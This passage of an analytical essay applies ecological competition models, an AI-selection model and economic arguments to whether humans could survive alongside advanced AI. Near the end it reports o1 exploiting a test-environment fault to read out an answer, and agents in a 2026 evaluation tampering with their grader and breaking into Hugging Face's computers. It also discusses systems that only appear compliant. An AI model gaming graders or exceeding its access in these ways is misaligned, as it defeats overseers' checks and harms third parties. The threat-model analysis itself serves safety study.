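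growth of *H* = *rh* × *H* × (1 − (*H* + *a* × *A*) ÷ *Kh*)

growth of *A* = *ra* × *A* × (1 − (*A* + *b* × *H*) ÷ *Ka*)

The capacities *Kh* and *Ka* are the numbers that humans and AI would each reach without the other, and *rh* and *ra* are their fastest possible growth rates. The parameters *a* and *b* describe how much the two overlap. Each unit of AI uses up *a* units of human capacity, and each unit of humans uses up *b* units of AI capacity.

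Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that humans alone would reach 10 units and AI alone would reach 100, that each AI unit costs humans 0.05 units of capacity, and that each human unit costs AI 0.1. Numbers stop changing when

*H* = 10 − 0.05 × *A*

*A* = 100 − 0.1 × *H*

which gives about 5 units of humans and 99.5 of AI. Here is the result for other AI capacities, with everything else the same:

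| AI capacity | AI at balance | Humans at balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 49.2 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 99.5 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 149.7 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |

Doubling AI capacity from 100 to 200 eliminates the humans, although each AI unit takes no more from them than before. In general, humans survive only if *Kh* is greater than *a* × *Ka*. Halving *a*, the amount each AI unit takes from humans, would raise the AI capacity that eliminates them from 200 to 400. If AI capacity kept growing, this would only delay their elimination. Preventing it would require reducing *a* to zero or capping the growth.

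The example also weakens the idea that humans would be safe because removing them isn't worth the trouble. With a capacity of 100, the AI would gain only half a unit if the humans vanished, so it has almost no reason to attack them, yet they still disappear when its capacity is 200.

Hernández-García and colleagues show that the stability of a mixture of species depends on how strongly they compete, not on their capacities, as long as the capacities allow every species a positive number. In the example, competition is weak enough for stable coexistence at every capacity below 200. From 200 upwards, the capacities no longer allow every species a positive number, so the species cannot coexist.

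The equations leave out much that matters for AI. They give every AI unit the same effect on humans, but a data centre in a desert takes less from people than one on a rice field. They treat capacity as fixed, whereas people decide how many data centres and power stations to build. Neither side can choose to spare the other, make laws or change which resources it uses. The equations also count only harm, though with a negative value of *a* they would describe AI that raises the number of people the Earth can support, as fertiliser did. The example shows that a small overlap can be fatal if the stronger side grows large enough, but not that AI will overlap with humans in this way.

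### The comparison with invasive species

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) disagree with more hopeful comparisons that assume little overlap between humans and AI. Because companies design AI to do what humans do, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that invasive species are a better comparison than predators, which occupy a different niche from their prey and must not hunt it to extinction because they need it to survive. When an invader has large advantages over a native species that lives in the same way, the native usually ends up with a smaller role, if it survives at all.

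A company that sells an AI accountant is trying to replace accountants, whereas a farmer who plants maize is not trying to replace chimpanzees at anything. Market pressure pushes AI into the work humans do because the payoff is largest there.

However, an AI accountant does not directly take what a human accountant lives on, whereas invasive species displace native ones by taking their food, light or nesting sites. The AI takes the accountant's wage, and it needs electricity, cooling, chips and some land. The comparison would hold only if losing wages led people to lose food and land, or if AI's own demand for land and energy became very large.

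Bengio and colleagues are also too reassuring about predators, because a predator with other food can hunt one kind of prey to extinction. The people who ate orangutans in Kalimantan did not depend on them for food. This doesn't undermine the wider point they draw from nature, that peaceful arrangements need either mutual benefit or a balance of power. They expect a self-preserving AI to keep a bargain with humans only as long as it needs them.

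### A model in which humans and AI depend on each other

AI systems currently need people to build, pay for and repair them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, MIT researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether that dependence would protect humans. They treat AI as a population under natural selection, in which the systems that get copied most become the most common, whether or not they want anything.

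Their basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a model. Instances that follow the same policy form a lineage, such as a family of models. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment, and a human generation spans 25 to 120 of these. The main assumptions are:

- An instance either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spends everything on making more copies, which they call self-directed. Lineages differ in the share of their instances that are aligned.
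- In each AI generation there is a probability *p* of a shock, such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown, that hits all of a lineage's instances at once.
- After a shock, instances recover through the lineage's own repairs or through human help. Humans help an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how well they target their help.
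- Without AI, the human population grows at a steady rate. Aligned activity raises that rate, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people.

In ordinary times, a lineage that helps humans makes fewer copies than its rivals. After a shock it has an advantage, because humans repair its instances first. Selection can therefore favour some helpful behaviour as a kind of insurance. When repairs are all that humans offer, the favoured share of aligned instances is

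share = *p* ÷ *c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *h*) ÷ (2*s* − 1)

where *h* is the lineage's own repair capacity divided by that of humans, and a result below 0 or above 1 counts as 0 or 1. Suppose that shocks come in 2% of generations and that helping costs 10% of an instance's resources. If humans target their help perfectly and the AI cannot repair itself at all, the favoured share is 20%. If they make mistakes 5% of the time, it falls to about 15%. If the AI can also do a tenth as much repair work as humans can, it falls to about 4%. Once the AI can do about a fifth as much, selection favours no alignment, however well humans aim their help.

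Humans may need a larger share than that to survive. The required share is

required share = (*harm* − *g* ÷ *L*) ÷ (*benefit* + *harm*)

Here *g* is the human growth rate without AI, and *L* is the greatest influence AI can have on human numbers. *Harm* is the effect of self-directed AI activity per unit of that influence, and *benefit* is the effect of aligned activity per unit. If the influence has no limit and the harm and benefit are equal, half of AI activity must be aligned. If the influence has no limit, 20% would be enough only if the benefit were at least four times the harm.

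The model's outcomes depend on whether AI could outgrow humans without human repairs:

| Situation | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI can outgrow humans unaided, and its aligned share is above the required share | keep growing | keeps growing |
| AI can outgrow humans unaided, and its aligned share is below the required share | die out | outnumbers humans ever further |
| AI can outgrow humans unaided, and its growing numbers share a fixed supply of human repairs | die out, if the required share is above zero | outnumbers humans ever further |
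| AI can outgrow humans unaided, and people who target their help gain nothing over those who don't bother | die out, if the required share is above zero | outnumbers humans ever further |
| AI can outgrow humans unaided, and human repair capacity rises with human numbers | grow or die out, depending partly on chance | keeps growing |
| AI cannot repair itself at all, and human repair capacity vanishes as humans do | never dwindle to nothing | shrinks when humans do |

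In the case that depends on chance, humans have to become numerous enough to make helping them worthwhile before AI becomes numerous enough to harm them badly. Lo and Zhao simulated this 1,000 times from the same starting point, and humans did so within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. They show two runs in detail. Humans survived in the one where five shocks set AI back in the first human generation, and died out in the one where only one shock did.

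This model is much richer than the competition equations, but Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms humans, which contradicts part of the niche argument. If the harm were small enough that *harm* × *L* stayed below *g*, the required share would be below zero, and humans would keep growing beside AI that never helped them. The niche argument is, in effect, that the harm is this small. The same comparison applies to orangutans. In the Borneo model, they can withstand losses of 1% a year, but not 2%, because their population would otherwise grow by slightly more than 1% a year.

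Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they do not derive the effect on human numbers from an account of who produces, consumes or owns what. They also call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They assume the human population would grow steadily without AI, which is generous given how far birth rates have fallen in many countries. The model does support a warning that an AI's need for people protects them only if people reward the systems that help them, and that this protection disappears as AI learns to do without people.

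The model also bears on the hope that humans could write lasting rules before they became the weaker party. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people cut the replication of any system they judge to be self-directed, and this favours systems that really comply only if the cut is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller cut doesn't deter, and a larger one favours systems that merely appear compliant, because people sometimes penalise honest ones by mistake. If control later ends and people stop favouring helpful systems, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to a selfish rival, can fall to about 8% of what it was within one human generation. This assumes that helping reduces replication by 5% per AI generation and that there are 50 AI generations per human one.

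*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) starts from the more hopeful assumption that humans and AI benefit each other and that governance restrains conflict between them. Its simulations check that its equations can produce the outcomes the theory predicts. The simulations use invented values rather than real-world estimates, so they can't show which of those outcomes is likely.

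### From lost wages to lost land

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) supply a step missing from the comparison with invasive species. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that economies serve people fairly well because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour has been about 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because someone needs their work and pays them for it. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of that money would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

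Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. When it is relative, people stay comfortable, perhaps through shares, state payments or a basic income, but control a shrinking part of the economy. When it is absolute, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as most goods get cheaper. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on, because serving AI pays better.

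An AI economy could leave humans without room even if no AI wanted them gone, much as companies turned orangutan forest into plantations one profitable decision at a time. Unlike humans, orangutans never had any income to lose.

Cheaper goods do not by themselves make land more expensive, though. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another in fixed supply, such as land. Its main claim is that rents on the fixed good depend on total spending on the automated good, not on its price alone. Suppose people spend 60 of every 100 units of income on machine-made goods and 40 on land, and the price of the goods halves. If people buy twice as many goods, they still spend 60, and rents don't change. If they buy only 50% more, they spend 45, and the 15 they save goes into bidding for the same land, which raises rents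 to 55.

If people kept ownership of land and energy, growing AI demand would raise rents and make the owners richer, while tenants without work would have to pay those rents from a smaller income. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore depends on ownership as much as on technology. But owners would still have to keep their property in a state that no longer needed their taxes or labour, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served people largely because the states needed them.

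*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like theirs for combining a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection has force, because building AI takes huge investments and a working supply of power and chips, and a society in which most people had lost their incomes might not keep providing them. Mass unemployment could also lead voters to stop the process long before anyone went hungry. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that competition would punish companies and governments that held back, and that AI could also shape public opinion. Neither side has shown which pressure would be stronger.

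### Whether humans could trade for their keep

A common reply is that even much weaker parties gain from trade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses this argument in the 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He first uses two invented countries to explain which part of it is correct. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead sends Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45. Both gain, although Freedonia makes both goods faster.

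Under the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes both parties will continue to exist. The principle shows that trading beats not trading, but not that trading beats taking the other side's land. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to cover the cost of feeding them.

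Suppose a field feeds a worker whose labour is worth 10 units a year to an AI, and the same field covered in solar panels would be worth 100. If the AI can take the field, it gains more by taking it than by employing the worker. If the worker owns the field and the law protects that ownership, the AI has to rent it, and the worker can ask for anything up to 100. The worker then lives on rent rather than wages, and does better than before. So the trade argument works only if something stops the stronger side from taking what it wants, and comparative advantage does not do that.

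Wages look like a poor long-term substitute for property. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will keep an advantage mainly in work that needs a body and work whose quality is hard to measure, and that both areas are shrinking. For a time, people may check AI agents' work and set the agents' goals. But the paper predicts that AI models of the physical world will erode even the practical experience that this judgement depends on.

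### The cost of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay mainly addresses the claim that superintelligent AI would have no use for the Earth because the Solar System is so big. He imagines AI systems enclosing the Sun in a shell of energy collectors. To keep the Earth lit, they would have to leave a gap of about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but almost certainly wouldn't pay, because being able to spare money is no reason to give it to a stranger.

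The essay shows only that size alone does not protect humans, so their survival depends on whether the AI cares about them. A commenter in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a forum discussion of the essay, replies that an AI would not need to care much if sparing the Earth takes so few resources. It is unremarkable for a person to give a tiny fraction of their wealth to protect some animal, and people do pay to keep alive apes that bring them no profit.

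By Yudkowsky's figures, sparing humans also seems to require only a small share of the available energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Farming enough food for them takes a far larger share, since crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them and, in most fields, grow for only part of the year. But the total would still be negligible to a civilisation that could use all the Sun's energy.

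Sparing humans would take an AI few of its resources, but that helps only if the AI cares about humans, and even slight care might be the wrong kind. Someone might spare a few chimpanzees in a zoo and clear the rest of the forest. Yudkowsky says that engineers do not know how to give an AI lasting concern for humans, and that if they did, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. He and those who are reassured by how little it would take to spare humans therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI would care, which economics cannot settle.

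He also has to explain why an AI would want so much energy, since humans often stop working once they have enough and an AI might do the same. He answers that a company whose AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody would count it as a failure and build another, because buyers pay for systems that keep working on hard problems. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a computer security test whose target program had failed to start. The model found a fault in the testing setup, used it to start a new copy of the target and read out the answer.

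Lo and Zhao describe a similar, more recent case, a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Both cases show that systems can pursue an assigned task by means that nobody intended. They are weaker evidence that systems want to gather resources without limit, because both involved a bounded task with a score.

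But the argument needs only one greedy AI. If a hundred AI systems are content with little and one keeps expanding, that one will determine how much land is left. This holds as long as nothing restrains the expanding system, but the others may well have reasons to restrain it. Yudkowsky himself favours an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

### Leaving the Earth to humans

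Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, a blog essay written with the AI model Claude, suggests how humans and AI could avoid competitive exclusion. Grass survives alongside trees on mountains because trees can't grow above a certain altitude. Bardi thinks a similar "treeline" could separate humans from AI, because both need sunlight but would use it in different places. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and badly in cloudy forests and at high latitudes. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people.

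Space would suit AI even better. Sunlight there delivers 1,360 watts per square metre around the clock, while Bardi estimates an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth. He expects AI to move mostly into orbit, get its minerals from the Moon, Mars and asteroids, and leave most of the Earth's surface alone.

This is the niche argument in its most concrete form, and it matches the field studies' finding that chimpanzees persist on steep slopes that people find hard to farm. But Bardi himself describes his essay as speculative, and AI systems would first have to build the rockets, panels and chips for this move on Earth, using the Earth's energy and minerals. The danger to humans would come in that period. Even afterwards, having a better site elsewhere would not by itself make AI systems give up the Earth, just as an owner of two farms seldom abandons the poorer one while it still makes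 a profit.

The record of lost forest and eaten crops contradicts Bardi's further claim that chimpanzees and bonobos were never in direct competition with people. People wanted the land the trees stood on, even though they never wanted to live in the trees.

Even in his good outcome, he expects AI to take most of the remaining minerals, and humans to recycle the ruins of their old cities, lose much of their technology and decline in number. Many would call that survival, but it falls far short of what conservationists mean by coexistence. He supports his last step, that a superior intelligence must be merciful, with Shakespeare, religion and the novels of Ursula Le Guin rather than with evidence.

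### Electricity and jobs so far

If AI were already squeezing people out, the signs should appear first in its use of energy and its effect on work. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's consumption. They used about 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%, and at that rate their consumption would double in about four and a half years. The 2025 total averages 55 gigawatts, or 7% of the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use.

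These totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs, stream films and run ordinary websites, so the rise does not measure AI alone. More importantly, the computers work for people. A household that uses an AI system chooses to use electricity that way, much as it does when it runs a dishwasher. In the competition equations, the totals show that *A* is growing but do not measure *a*, the amount each unit takes away from humans. To estimate *a*, researchers would need to know how much data centres raise the price of power for other users and how much farmland and water they take from other uses, after allowing for the power stations that their demand pays for.

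A growth rate measured over a single year is not a safe basis for a forecast. Shortages of chips or grid connections could slow growth, and profitable new uses could speed it up. A small share today is also little reassurance, because oil palm covered little of Borneo when it began to spread.

The evidence on work is more contested. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Wu (September 2026) disputes the evidence that AI is hurting young workers. AI could cause a gap like this by doing the simple tasks that beginners used to do, but so could anything else that hit the same occupations at the same time, such as higher interest rates or a slump in hiring after a boom.

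Even if AI explains the whole gap, the finding concerns entry-level jobs in some careers, and young people who don't get those jobs may find others. Past technologies closed off some kinds of work and opened new ones. If the gap has another cause, that would be little reassurance about more capable systems, since the niche argument is about AI that can do nearly everything people do. Labour's share of income would be a better test of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. If that share fell well below its long-standing 60% in the United States and stayed there, while owners of computing power took the difference, the link between work and livelihood would be weakening as they predict.

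Neither set of data can show how AI would treat humans once it no longer depended on them, just as a survey of orangutans taken before anyone planted oil palm could not show how they would fare on plantations. People still decide what to build, own nearly everything AI uses and can switch it off, so today's figures come from an economy in which humans are the stronger party.
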